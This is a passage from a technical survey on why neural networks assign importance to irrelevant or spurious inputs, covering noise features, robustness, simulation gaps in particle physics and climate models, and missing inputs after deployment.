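Permutation importance can reveal the problem if the analyst computes it on held-out data. Shuffling a noise input raises the error on the training examples, because its values happen to correlate with the labels there. On new examples the expected error stays the same, because the shuffled values are as uninformative as the original ones. The gradient score is the same in both cases, because it reflects the weight the model learned for the noise input.

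### Learners that are indifferent to rotation

In the table, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of noise inputs to keep the error constant. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that a large family of learning methods has this weakness in the worst case. These are the methods whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are rotated in both the training and test data. Rotation replaces the original inputs with mixtures of them, such as a blend of age and weight.

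A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent is in this family if its starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Its first layer uses the inputs only in weighted sums, which stay the same if the inputs and the weights rotate together.

Ng's theorem concerns tasks in which the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold. For any rotation-indifferent method, some task of this kind requires at least a constant times $d/\epsilon$ examples to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ reliably. A good method for selecting inputs needs a number proportional only to $\ln d$. The difference arises because a rotation-indifferent method does not favor rules based on one input over those based on a mixture of all $d$, so it has to find the right direction among all possible ones.

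Whether a penalty on large weights helps depends on its form. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, and rotating the weight vector does not change this sum. The weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same sum of squares, so the penalty does not favour using one input over using two. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, which gives 1 for the first pair and about 1.41 for the second. It therefore favours solutions that use few inputs and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ng proves that the number of examples needed for logistic regression with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs.

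Ng tested both penalties on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, of which only one mattered. With the L2 penalty, the error rate quickly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant inputs grew. With the L1 penalty, it stayed very low even at 1,000 inputs. The results were similar when three inputs mattered.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a network may do much better on a given task. It also doesn't cover some networks. Convolutional networks depend on which pixels are neighbours, and the Adam optimizer adjusts the step for each weight separately, which makes training depend on the original input coordinates.

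### Adding and removing noise in real tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested whether irrelevant inputs harm networks. They compared networks to ensembles of decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time and so depend on the original input axes. Their benchmark had 45 datasets with columns of different kinds, and they tried about 400 random settings of each model on each dataset. The trees were more accurate however many settings were tried.

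To find out why, they ranked the inputs of the numerical classification datasets with a random forest and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half of the inputs were removed. Trees trained only on the removed inputs did poorly, which suggests that most of those inputs were uninformative rather than duplicates of others.

Removing these inputs narrowed the gap between the trees and a fully connected residual network (ResNet). Adding random noise inputs widened the gap between the trees and fully connected networks.

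Grinsztajn and colleagues then rotated the data at random. The ResNet's accuracy did not change, but the other models' accuracy fell so far that the networks now beat the trees. When they removed the less important half of the inputs before rotating, the other models lost less accuracy. This fits Ng's explanation, since a rotation spreads each irrelevant input across all the new ones.

The experiments measured accuracy, not the importance that the networks gave to noise, so they are only indirect evidence of spurious importance. Because every dataset had more than ten examples per input, the experiments also left out the cases where chance correlations are strongest. Irrelevant inputs hindered the networks, but the networks also struggled to learn functions that change abruptly.

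One remedy is to build the original axes into the network. The FT-Transformer in the same study first converts each input separately into a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and it was more robust to noise inputs than the fully connected networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that very different kinds of embedding seem to help, perhaps because they all break rotation invariance.

Designing a model for tables does not guarantee this benefit. *TabPFN* (2022) presents a transformer trained in advance on artificial datasets so that it can classify a new table in about a second. The first version lost accuracy when its developers added uninformative inputs, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, stayed about the same. The developers suggested including more such inputs in the artificial datasets. Later tabular models may behave differently.

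### How much of the noise a network memorizes

The neuron with 10,000 noise inputs stores traces of its training labels in the noise weights. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* measures this effect by giving a trained model only the noise part of a training example. In two simplified models of wide networks that fit their training data exactly, the output is then approximately

$$b + \gamma\,(y - \hat{y}),$$

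where $y$ is the example's label and $\hat{y}$ is what the model would have predicted for the whole example if it had never trained on it. The term $b$ is that same untrained-on-it model's output for the noise part, and it carries no information about the label. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the noise part looks to the whole example from inside the model.

Suppose the label is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If the model would have predicted 0.2 anyway, the noise alone raises its output by 0.2. If it would have predicted 0.9, the noise raises the output by only 0.025. A model memorizes noise mainly on examples it could not have predicted from the others, so memorization weakens as the model generalizes better.

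The value of $\gamma$ rises with the share of inputs that are noise and also depends on the activation function. When half of the inputs are noise, $\gamma$ is 0.25 for one activation function in the paper's experiments and 0.004 for another. The choice of network can therefore matter as well as the amount of data.

The researchers also put frames of random noise around MNIST images (10 pixels wide) and CIFAR-10 images (8 pixels wide), then showed trained networks only the frames. As the training set grew, the networks became more accurate on normal test images and recovered fewer labels from the frames. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

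### When a penalty increases reliance on the wrong input

The problem changes if the irrelevant input is correlated with a relevant one in the population. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this case for linear regression with an L2 penalty.

A model with two inputs, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, shows the mechanism. The target equals the first input. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights are as follows.

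| Penalty strength | Weight on the relevant input | Weight on the irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The penalty that rules out extreme weights such as (50, −49) also moves weight onto an irrelevant input. Only a very strong penalty makes that weight small again, and it also shrinks the weight on the useful input.

With limited data and noisy labels, some penalty usually improves test accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples and certain conditions on the inputs, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the irrelevant input still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on data from the same source will therefore get a model that relies partly on the irrelevant input. This reliance does no harm on the test data, because the irrelevant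 input is still correlated with the relevant one.

Networks with many more parameters than training examples behave as if they had such a penalty even when the developer sets none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network whose first layer stays random. The built-in penalty is proportional to $d/n$, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a common type of neuron, it was about 0.05. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network also kept relying on the colour of digits and the background of boats and trucks when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

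### A few marked images among 60,000

A large training set can still contain very few examples of a particular pattern. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of images from one class in the 60,000-image MNIST training set. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

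Random noise spread over the whole image had the strongest effect. The networks learned to associate it with the class from only one to three training images containing it, and this also held on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Small patches in one place generally had a weaker effect, which is consistent with small contributions from many inputs adding up.

| Marked training images | Share of the training set | Effect |
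|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.002% to 0.005% | The strongest pattern raises the probability of the class |
| About 10 to 100 | 0.02% to 0.2% | Accuracy on marked test images starts to fall further |

Accuracy on unmarked MNIST images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% in all the networks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The strongest pattern lowered accuracy even in networks not trained on it, so learning the association explains only part of the drop in accuracy on marked images.

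A large training set offers little protection against a spurious pattern because most of its images don't contain it. If only three images contain the pattern and all three are zeros, the pattern predicts "zero" perfectly in the training set, and adding 60,000 images without it would not change that. Protection depends on the number of examples that contain the pattern but belong to other classes.

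Yang and colleagues found the same effect with natural backgrounds. They removed all training photographs with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back ten that showed a single class of object. In five of nine trials, this caused the network to misclassify significantly more objects of other classes in that setting as the class in the ten photographs.

Weight decay and random noise in the training inputs both reduced the reliance with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it. Two methods for making a trained network forget chosen examples were not effective.

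### Why robustness takes more examples

A training set large enough for accurate predictions may be too small for robust ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for a simple two-class task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input is normally distributed, with a mean that changes sign with the label and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

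Suppose there are 160,000 inputs, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 12. The learner has no information about which inputs have which sign, so it multiplies each of the $n$ training examples by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as weights. Each weight is the true mean plus an error with a standard deviation of $12/\sqrt{n}$.

With a single training example, the errors in the weights are 12 times as large as the means. On a new example, the true parts of the weights still add up to 160,000 in the correct direction, while the errors mostly cancel and leave a spread of about 58,000, so the classifier is wrong only 0.3% of the time.

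A worst-case perturbation of 0.25 per input, about 2% of the standard deviation, prevents the cancellation and lowers the output by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. This drop of about 384,000 is more than enough to reverse the answer. With 12 training examples, the errors in the weights are smaller, and a worst-case perturbation of the same size lowers the output by only 115,000.

| Training examples | Error rate, unaltered inputs | Error rate under attack |
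|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 88% |
| 12 | below 0.001% | 0.5% |

In general, averaging gives a robust classifier once the number of training examples $n$ reaches a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each input. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other method can succeed with far fewer examples. When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$ and $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\ln d$, every learning method has an error rate of about one half under attack, the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

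The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. If every input value is +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each altered value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for both accuracy and robustness, whereas a linear classifier without rounding still needs many to be robust. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness.

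For photographs, the evidence is less direct. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 until the network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images. It reached 87% accuracy on unaltered test images but only 47% under attack. Robust networks have since improved considerably, so the gap was partly due to the methods available in 2018. When training images were added for a network that reads photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did, as the theory suggests.

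### What more data repairs

More data can increase a network's reliance on a biased input, because chance correlations shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while a correlation caused by bias in the data does not. Suppose a camera fault has a correlation of 0.2 with the target across all the photographs a developer can collect, and there are also 10,000 noise inputs. With 100 examples, several hundred noise inputs would typically have a stronger correlation with the target than the fault does. With 10,000 examples, the noise correlations fall below about 0.043, well under the fault's 0.2.

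More data may not help even when a better rule is available. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task in which the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in nearly every example. Each training step uses new examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorize.

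A two-layer network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly, its remaining errors give it little training signal for learning the real rule. After training on as many examples as it would need to learn that rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and zero on those where it fails. The proof requires these exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If they remain a constant share of the examples, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but does not forget the shortcut.

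A developer can often tell chance from bias by splitting the data. In a set of 100 examples, about 25 of 10,000 noise inputs will have a correlation stronger than 0.3. About 25 will also pass that threshold in a second, separate set, but on average fewer than 0.1 inputs will pass it in both. An input that ranks highly in both sets is therefore unlikely to do so by chance.

A correlation that appears in both the training set and the held-out set may still result from a bias, since both sets come from the same source. Splitting the data also can't reveal an input that never varies in the data and whose weight is never updated in training, or an error that a simulator puts into every example it generates. Detecting these problems requires examples from a different source.

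## Networks trained on simulated data

Scientists often train networks on simulations because only a simulator can provide the right answer for every example. A particle detector records what came out of a collision but not which process produced it, while in a simulation that process is known. However, simulated data differ from real data, a mismatch called the simulation gap, and test accuracy does not reveal this gap when the test data come from the same simulator.

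*A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) separates two kinds of harm from inaccurate simulations. (The LHC is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.) One is that the network is worse than it could be at separating signal events, the kind physicists are looking for, from other events. This makes the results less precise, but the conclusions are still correct if physicists know how often the network accepts each kind of real event. The other is bias, which arises when physicists take those acceptance rates from an inaccurate simulation. Suppose a network accepts 60% of simulated signal events but only 45% of real ones. If 100 real signal events occur, the network accepts 45, and physicists who assume the 60% rate infer that there were 75.

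### Why checks on single inputs miss errors

To validate a simulation, physicists compare it with real data in a control region, a part of the data where they expect little or no signal. They usually compare the distribution of one input at a time, and sometimes the correlations between pairs.

These comparisons can miss errors in how inputs are related. Suppose three inputs each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, but their product is always +1 in the simulation and always −1 in real data. Each input and each pair of inputs then has the same distribution in both. But a network whose answer depends on the sign of the product will give the reverse answer on every real example.

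With 200 inputs, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. A joint histogram of all 200 inputs, with ten bins per input, would have $10^{200}$ cells, too many for any experiment to fill.

An error in the simulation can also be too small to notice in any single input. If the control region has 10,000 events, the average of an input has a statistical error of 0.01 standard deviations, which would hide a shift of the same size. For a linear neuron with 200 inputs and random weights, shifting every input by 0.01 standard deviations in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by about 0.11 standard deviations, or 11 times the statistical error of the average output.

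Physicists often compare the network's output as well as its inputs, which would reveal this shift. But they can make the comparison only in the control region, and the simulator may have errors that affect only signal events.

Physicists also estimate how uncertain each input is and work out the effect on the result. With many inputs, this requires knowing how the errors in different inputs vary together, but Nachman notes that the full set of these relations is often unknown and impractically large. For some effects, such as how quarks turn into observable particles, physicists run two different simulators and treat the difference between them as the uncertainty. A network that is insensitive to this difference may still be sensitive to errors that both simulators share.

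### A jet described by about 200 numbers

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) tested how much such errors could matter. Their networks classified jets, the narrow sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The signal was jets from the decay of a Z boson, a heavy particle, and the background was jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. The simulation described each jet by the momentum and two direction angles of up to 64 constituents, or about 200 numbers.

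The low-level network used all of these numbers. The high-level network first reduced them to four quantities that physicists understand well: the jet's momentum, direction and mass, and a measure of whether its energy has two centres. The low-level network had an AUC of 0.88, and the high-level network had an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random signal event above a random background event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

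For a search, the more relevant measure is discovery sensitivity. If an experiment expects $S$ signal events among $B$ background events, and $B$ is much larger, the signal stands out by about $S/\sqrt{B}$ standard deviations. A network that accepts a share $\epsilon_S$ of the signal and $\epsilon_B$ of the background multiplies this by

$$\frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}.$$

For example, accepting 50% of the signal and 4% of the background multiplies the sensitivity by 2.5. The low-level network's best value was about 2.5, and the high-level network reached about 1.5.

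Nachman and Shimmin altered the jets in two ways. In the first, they followed the gradient for each signal jet, changing each constituent's momentum by up to about 1% and its angles by up to 0.01. This reduced the sensitivity of both networks by about 30%. But the method changed only signal jets, and it could distort quantities that physicists can check.

The second kind of change came from another network, trained to alter both signal and background jets by up to about 2%. It learned to give signal jets background-like classifier scores while barely changing the mass, momentum and classifier scores of background jets. Because the network applies one rule to every jet, it acts like a consistent error in the simulator.

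The researchers then treated the altered jets as real data and ran the usual checks. In the control region, the distributions of classifier score, jet momentum and jet mass agreed with the unaltered simulation within statistical error. But the predicted sensitivity differed from the true value by about 25% for the low-level network and 15% for the high-level one.

If physicists expected a signal of five standard deviations, their usual threshold for claiming a discovery, a 25% loss would leave 3.75. They might miss a real particle or wrongly conclude that it does not exist.

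The low-level network was still better at finding the signal. Its factor of 2.5 falls to about 1.9 when reduced by a quarter, which is more than the high-level network achieved on unaltered jets. The main danger is that physicists would not know the true sensitivity.

The test also favoured the high-level network, because much of that network's power comes from the jet's mass, which the second kind of change had to leave almost unchanged. The first kind of change had no such restriction, and it reduced the sensitivity of both networks by about the same proportion.

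Nachman and Shimmin interrupted the training of the low-level network at several points to see when the fragility appeared. When the network was only as good as the high-level one, the altered jets hardly affected it. Further training tended to increase both its performance and its fragility, although random starting weights produced some exceptions. They suggest that the information the network learns late in training is more sensitive to small changes. This information resembles the fragile but useful patterns in photographs. Stopping training early could therefore keep part of the low-level network's advantage while making it less sensitive to simulation errors.

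As a control, they applied random changes from the same range to the jets, but they do not discuss the results. Random changes would probably do much less damage because their effects mostly cancel.

### Preserving the statistics of a whole dataset

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSERVAttack, a method designed to pass the standard checks. It limits how much the statistics of the whole dataset change, but not how much each event changes. If one event's momentum rises from 50 to 80 units and another's falls from 80 to 50, the histogram of momentum stays the same, even though both events have changed a lot.

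For each input of each event, the algorithm uses the gradient to find the direction that increases the classifier's error. It tries changes of several sizes in that direction and keeps the one that least disturbs the histograms and the correlations between pairs of inputs. If every change would disturb them too much, it leaves the input unchanged. It repeats this ten times, but normally stops altering an event once the classifier's answer has changed.

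The researchers applied the method to two tasks, training ten networks for each. The first task was to use 30 inputs to recognise events containing a Higgs boson, and the second was to use 87 inputs to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from jets produced by W bosons. On average, the changes reversed the network's answer for 89% of events in the first task and 67.5% in the second.

Bechtle and colleagues call the changes to the histograms and correlations minor, but they judge this partly by eye and set no threshold for statistical significance. In the 87-input task, the correlation matrix changed by 18% of its overall size, which implies that a typical correlation changed by about 0.02 or more. With 100,000 events, the statistical error of a correlation is only about 0.003, so a careful comparison could detect the difference.

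A second network could also detect the altered events. The researchers trained it on altered and unaltered events from the Higgs task, then tested it on events altered to fool other classifiers of the same design. Removing the events it flagged reduced the share that still fooled the classifier to between 5% and 8%. Altered events that pass the usual checks can therefore still differ from unaltered ones in ways a network can learn.

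The researchers used the same approach to look for such events in real data, training a detector on simulated jets and applying it to collisions that the CMS experiment at the LHC recorded in 2012. On average, the detector classified nearly the same share of real and simulated events as unaltered. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that events of this kind probably cannot fully explain why networks trained on simulations do worse on real data. But the detector learned to recognize only the changes that CONSERVAttack makes, so it may miss other errors in the simulation.

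A variant of the method kept the statistics nearly unchanged only in the control region and allowed large changes elsewhere. It reversed the classification of almost 80% of all events. This result is weaker evidence of fragility, because large enough changes to events outside the control region would cause almost any classifier to misclassify them.

### A fragile classifier with 12 inputs

CONSERVAttack can change an event by more than a detector could plausibly have mismeasured it. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, a largely overlapping team (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) limited the changes based on measurement uncertainty. For their first classifier, they assumed standard uncertainties of 2% for momentum and 0.1% for angles, and capped changes at three times those values. They also penalized large changes, changes that mostly went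 in one direction, and any visible distortion of the histograms.

This classifier distinguishes pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons using 12 inputs, such as the momentum of the two strongest jets. The changes reduced its AUC from 0.842 to 0.815. When Flek and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to tell altered events from unaltered ones, its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. A more powerful network might detect the changes, but neither the standard checks nor this additional one did.

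There are only 12 inputs, so their number cannot be the main reason for this fragility. According to Flek and colleagues, most of the events whose classification changed were already close to the decision boundary, so a small change was enough to move them across it. This can happen with any number of inputs.

They also tested two larger networks. One was a graph neural network that tells quark jets from gluon jets using six numbers for each of up to 50 particle tracks. The other was a transformer that estimates whether undetected particles carried away a large momentum, using four numbers per track.

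| Classifier | AUC, unaltered events | AUC, altered events | After retraining on both, unaltered events | After retraining on both, altered events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks or W bosons, 12 inputs | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Quark or gluon jets, up to 300 inputs | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Large missing momentum or not, four inputs per track | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.666 |

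The smallest network lost the most performance. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few dominant inputs, while the larger networks rely on many. The evidence is limited because the tasks and the assumed uncertainties also differed. The larger networks also started with a smaller advantage over guessing. The three networks lost about 8%, 6% and 6% of their advantage.

More inputs can still make an error easier to hide. Bechtle and colleagues applied CONSERVAttack to an artificial task with two inputs, where the background events form a ring around the signal. The attack fooled the classifier on only 35% of the background events it targeted, and the changes to the histograms were easy to see because two inputs were too few to spread the changes thinly.

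Retraining on a mixture of unaltered and altered events restored most of the lost performance in all three tasks, with little or no decline on unaltered events. Flek and colleagues regard this as a partial repair. The altered events came from an attack on the original network, so the test does not show how well the retrained network would perform on events altered specifically to attack it.

In the first task, a simple set of thresholds on the number of jets and their momentum accepted 39.4% of the top-quark events, whether or not they were altered. At the same rate of background rejection, the network accepted 60% of the unaltered events and 58% of the altered ones. As with the jet networks, the more fragile method still detected more of the signal.

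### Nature is not an adversary

All these tests use changes chosen to do harm, whereas a simulator's errors come from approximations in the physics. Nachman and Shimmin acknowledge this when they compare their perturbations to the work of a "demon" that intervenes between a collision and its measurement, and say that no such demon exists.

They reply that the test can set an upper limit on an error that nobody knows how to measure. If a network withstands the worst case, physicists can reasonably ignore errors of that kind. Otherwise, the result is only an upper limit, and the real error may be much smaller.

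This argument requires the test to find the worst case, which is not guaranteed. Nachman and Shimmin note that a successful attack gives only a "lower bound for the upper bound", since a better attack might do more damage. Their changes also could not add particles to a jet or split one particle into two, although such effects are particularly hard to simulate. A network that passes the test may therefore still be vulnerable to errors the test does not cover.

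A simulator's errors are not entirely independent of the weights of a network trained on it, which also weakens the objection. If the simulator exaggerates a difference between signal and background, training gives weight to that difference. One mistake in the physics can also shift many inputs together, and the effects then need not cancel as random noise does.

A large drop in performance is therefore a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of the actual error. Flek and colleagues similarly describe their result as the range of effects that the assumed uncertainties allow, and say that it does not imply a real bias.

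Bechtle and colleagues propose a rule for using such tests. Physicists first remove the events that a detector flags as altered. If the share of events that still fool the classifier is within the known uncertainties, and the detector flags real and simulated events equally often, no further correction is needed. Otherwise, physicists should look for missing effects in the simulation and, if they find none, add an uncertainty to the result. The rule is difficult to apply in practice because the share of events that fool the classifier is not in the same units as the uncertainty of a physical measurement, so physicists would first have to work out how those events affect the final result.

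### Inferring the settings of a simulator

The simulation gap can cause serious errors even without an adversary. Neural posterior estimation uses a network to work out which simulator settings, called parameters, would produce given observations. In an epidemic simulator, one parameter might be the infection rate.

The researcher draws many parameter values from a plausible range and runs the simulator with each. The network learns to take the simulated data as input and output a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior. After training, the researcher gives it the real data. The method is fast and useful when the simulator is too complex for a direct calculation.

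*Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems that arise when the simulator is wrong. The real data may lie outside the range of the simulations, where training does not determine the network's answer. Even an exactly calculated posterior can be misleading if the model is wrong.

One of their examples separates the two problems. The simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The network receives the average and variance of these numbers and has to infer the distribution's mean. In the "real" data, the distribution's variance is 2.

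In the simulations, the variance of 100 numbers is usually within 0.14 of 1. The largest variance among 50,000 simulations is typically about 1.7. The real data have a variance of about 2, which is seven standard deviations above the simulated average, so the network has to extrapolate.

The variance should not matter here, because for normally distributed data it contains no information about the mean. If the range of plausible means is wide, an exact calculation with the wrong simulator would not use the observed variance and would centre its answer on the average of the 100 numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correct standard deviation is 0.14, so the calculation's 95% intervals would be somewhat too narrow and would contain the true mean about 83% of the time.

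The network did much worse. In Ward and colleagues' example, it confidently placed most of the probability far from the correct answer. It must have reacted to the unfamiliar variance, which is a case of spurious importance. The training data gave the network no reason to rely on the variance but did not determine how it should respond to a value near 2.

Even a small mismatch between simulated and observed data can degrade a network's estimates. In a simulated epidemic, Ward and colleagues moved 5% of each weekend's reported infections to the following Monday. Most summaries of the epidemic, such as its peak size, still matched the simulator's output, but the correlation between infections on successive days was much lower than the simulator would produce. The network's estimates of the infection and recovery rates were far more spread out than those of a method that allowed for the error.

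### Detecting and correcting the mismatch

Robust neural posterior estimation adds a model of how the observations might differ from the simulations. It assumes that each summary of the data has an even chance of being almost exactly right, and otherwise has an error that is usually small but occasionally very large. For each real dataset, the method generates many plausible versions of what the simulator would have produced without the error, gives each version to the network, and averages the outputs.

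In the example with the wrong variance, this method replaces the observed value near 2 with values from the network's training data, which brought the answer close to the correct one. The method also estimates the probability that each summary is wrong, and it correctly identified the variance as the wrong one. In the epidemic example, it flagged the correlation between successive days, which would lead a researcher towards the reporting delays.

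Ward and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 datasets for each of four tasks. It assigned higher probability to the true parameters than ordinary neural posterior estimation did, and was less overconfident. Adding the same kind of error to the simulated training data also helped, though slightly less. The researchers introduced all the mismatches themselves, so the tests do not show how the method performs on the unknown errors of a real simulator. The method also cannot always identify which summary is wrong, since two summaries can conflict even when either alone would be consistent with the simulator.

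Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, focus on warning users when real data differ from the simulations. Many systems for amortized Bayesian inference use one network to compress the data into a few summary numbers and another to turn those numbers into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues train the first network so that the summaries of simulated data follow a known distribution, such as a normal one. If the summaries of real data do not fit this distribution, the user knows that something is wrong. Training requires no real data.

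They check the summaries because a wrong posterior can look reasonable. In one experiment, a simulator of human reaction times left out the occasional slow responses that occur when someone's mind wanders. The network's posterior was very similar to that of a standard sampling method when the data fitted the simulator, but the two disagreed considerably when the data included the slow responses. Both methods used the same incomplete model, so the disagreement comes from the network's own errors as well as the missing effect.

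A warning does not correct the answer, and the check can miss an error that leaves the summaries unchanged. But the check is much faster than the robust method, which needs a new round of random sampling for every dataset. Schmitt and colleagues cite a study of more than a million datasets for which a comparable sampling method would have taken years.

They also describe two other repairs. Huang and colleagues learn summaries of the data that are less sensitive to contamination. Gloeckler and colleagues penalize networks whose posterior changes sharply when the data change slightly, which is similar to penalizing a classifier's slopes.

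These checks work best when real data look different from the simulations. They would be less effective against the changes Flek and colleagues constructed, which kept the altered events within the range of the simulated ones.

### Rain and the air above 10 kilometres

A network can also learn a relationship that holds in a simulation but has the wrong physical meaning. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to show individual clouds, so they need a separate formula for the effect of clouds on each box. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-Graining* (2019), Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton trained a network to supply this formula. They used data from a simulation with 4-kilometre grid spacing, averaged over boxes 160 kilometres wide.

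Simulations that used the network inside a coarse climate model crashed within a few days. An analysis of the network's slopes showed that it relied on a close association between rainfall and the state of the atmosphere above 10 kilometres. Storms carry heat and moisture upwards, so they largely determine the state of the air at that height. A network that predicts past rainfall can use this association safely. In the coupled model, however, the network's output changes the air it receives as input at the next step, so an error can reinforce itself. If an error grew by 10% per step, it would be about 100 times as large after 48 steps.

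Brenowitz and Bretherton found the harmful inputs by examining one network's slopes and using their knowledge of the atmosphere. When they removed these inputs, which came from the upper atmosphere, the simulations became stable, although the average climate still drifted slowly.

In 2024, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues made the selection more systematic in *Causally-Informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*. They used an algorithm to look for causal relationships in the simulated data and gave the network only the inputs that the algorithm identified as drivers of each output. This removed physically implausible dependences. When coupled to a climate model, the networks reproduced the climate of the more detailed simulation well. In climates outside the training data, they performed about as well as networks that used all the inputs.

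## Inputs that go missing after deployment

The climate modellers removed inputs before training, so their network could learn to work without them. After deployment, an input can disappear because a sensor breaks, a hospital skips a test or a data link fails, but the network keeps the weights it learned while that input was present. Most networks need a number for every input, so the software has to supply a value for the missing one.

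Suppose the two thermometers that always agree in the training data should both read 2, but the first reading is missing and the software fills in that thermometer's mean, 0. The weights (1, 0) then return 0, the weights (0, 1) return 2, and the weights (50, −49) return −98. The failure removed no information about the temperature, because the second thermometer still gives the correct answer, 2. Yet the model with weights (50, −49) is wrong by 100, while a model that ignored both thermometers and always answered 0 would be wrong by 2.

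### Reliance, substitutes and changed patterns

The model with weights (1, 0) fails because it relies entirely on the lost input. It then predicts the mean, as if it had no thermometers, although one still works.

The model with weights (50, −49) fails because replacing the missing reading with zero creates a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Zero is an ordinary value for the first thermometer, but not when the second reads 2. The model with weights (0, 1) still outputs 2 because its weight on the first input is zero. If the software filled the gap with the second reading instead, all three models would output 2.

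Missing inputs can also cause harm when the reason they are missing changes between training and use. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and doctors order a blood test for 90% of the ill patients but only 10% of the healthy ones. Only 2.7% of the patients without a result are ill, so a model learns that a missing result means low risk. If the laboratory's machine then breaks down and no patient has a result, 20% of the patients without one are ill, about seven times as many as the model predicts. The link between missing results and good health is a spurious correlation, and it can cause errors even in a model that handled missing results perfectly in training.

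### A different best predictor for each pattern

Ideally, a model would change its rule when an input disappears. In the earlier example where each thermometer has its own random error of variance 0.1, the best linear rule gives each of the two readings a weight of 0.48 and has a mean squared error of 0.048. With only one reading, the best weight is 0.91 and the mean squared error is 0.091.

If a model keeps its weights of 0.48 and receives 0 for the missing reading, its error rises from 0.048 to 0.30. The lost information accounts for the rise from 0.048 to 0.091. The rest, more than four fifths of the increase, comes from using weights meant for two readings when there is only one.

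Each input can be present or missing, so a model with $d$ inputs may face up to $2^d$ patterns. That is 4 patterns for two inputs and more than a billion for 30. Under squared error, the best prediction for a given pattern $m$ is the average target among all cases with the same observed values and the same pattern:

$$f^*(x_{\text{obs}}, m) = E[\,y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m\,].$$

The pattern appears in the formula because, as with the blood test, the absence of a value can itself carry information.

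Imputation can sometimes replace these separate rules. In the thermometer example, the best guess for the missing reading is 0.909 times the remaining reading. Filling in that guess and keeping the original weights gives 0.476 × (1 + 0.909) = 0.909 times the remaining reading, which is exactly the best rule for a single thermometer.

This works because the model is linear. In other models, filling in a missing input's average can give a different result from averaging the predictions over its possible values. For example, the fire alarm responds to the hotter of two sensors. Suppose one sensor reads 1 and the missing one is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Filling in the missing sensor's average, 1, makes the alarm output 1. With the real reading, the output would be 1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.5.

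Multiple imputation replaces a missing input with several plausible values and averages the resulting predictions. It can be slow. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) notes that if both the training and test data have missing values, an analyst may have to train several models and run each on several completed versions of every new case.

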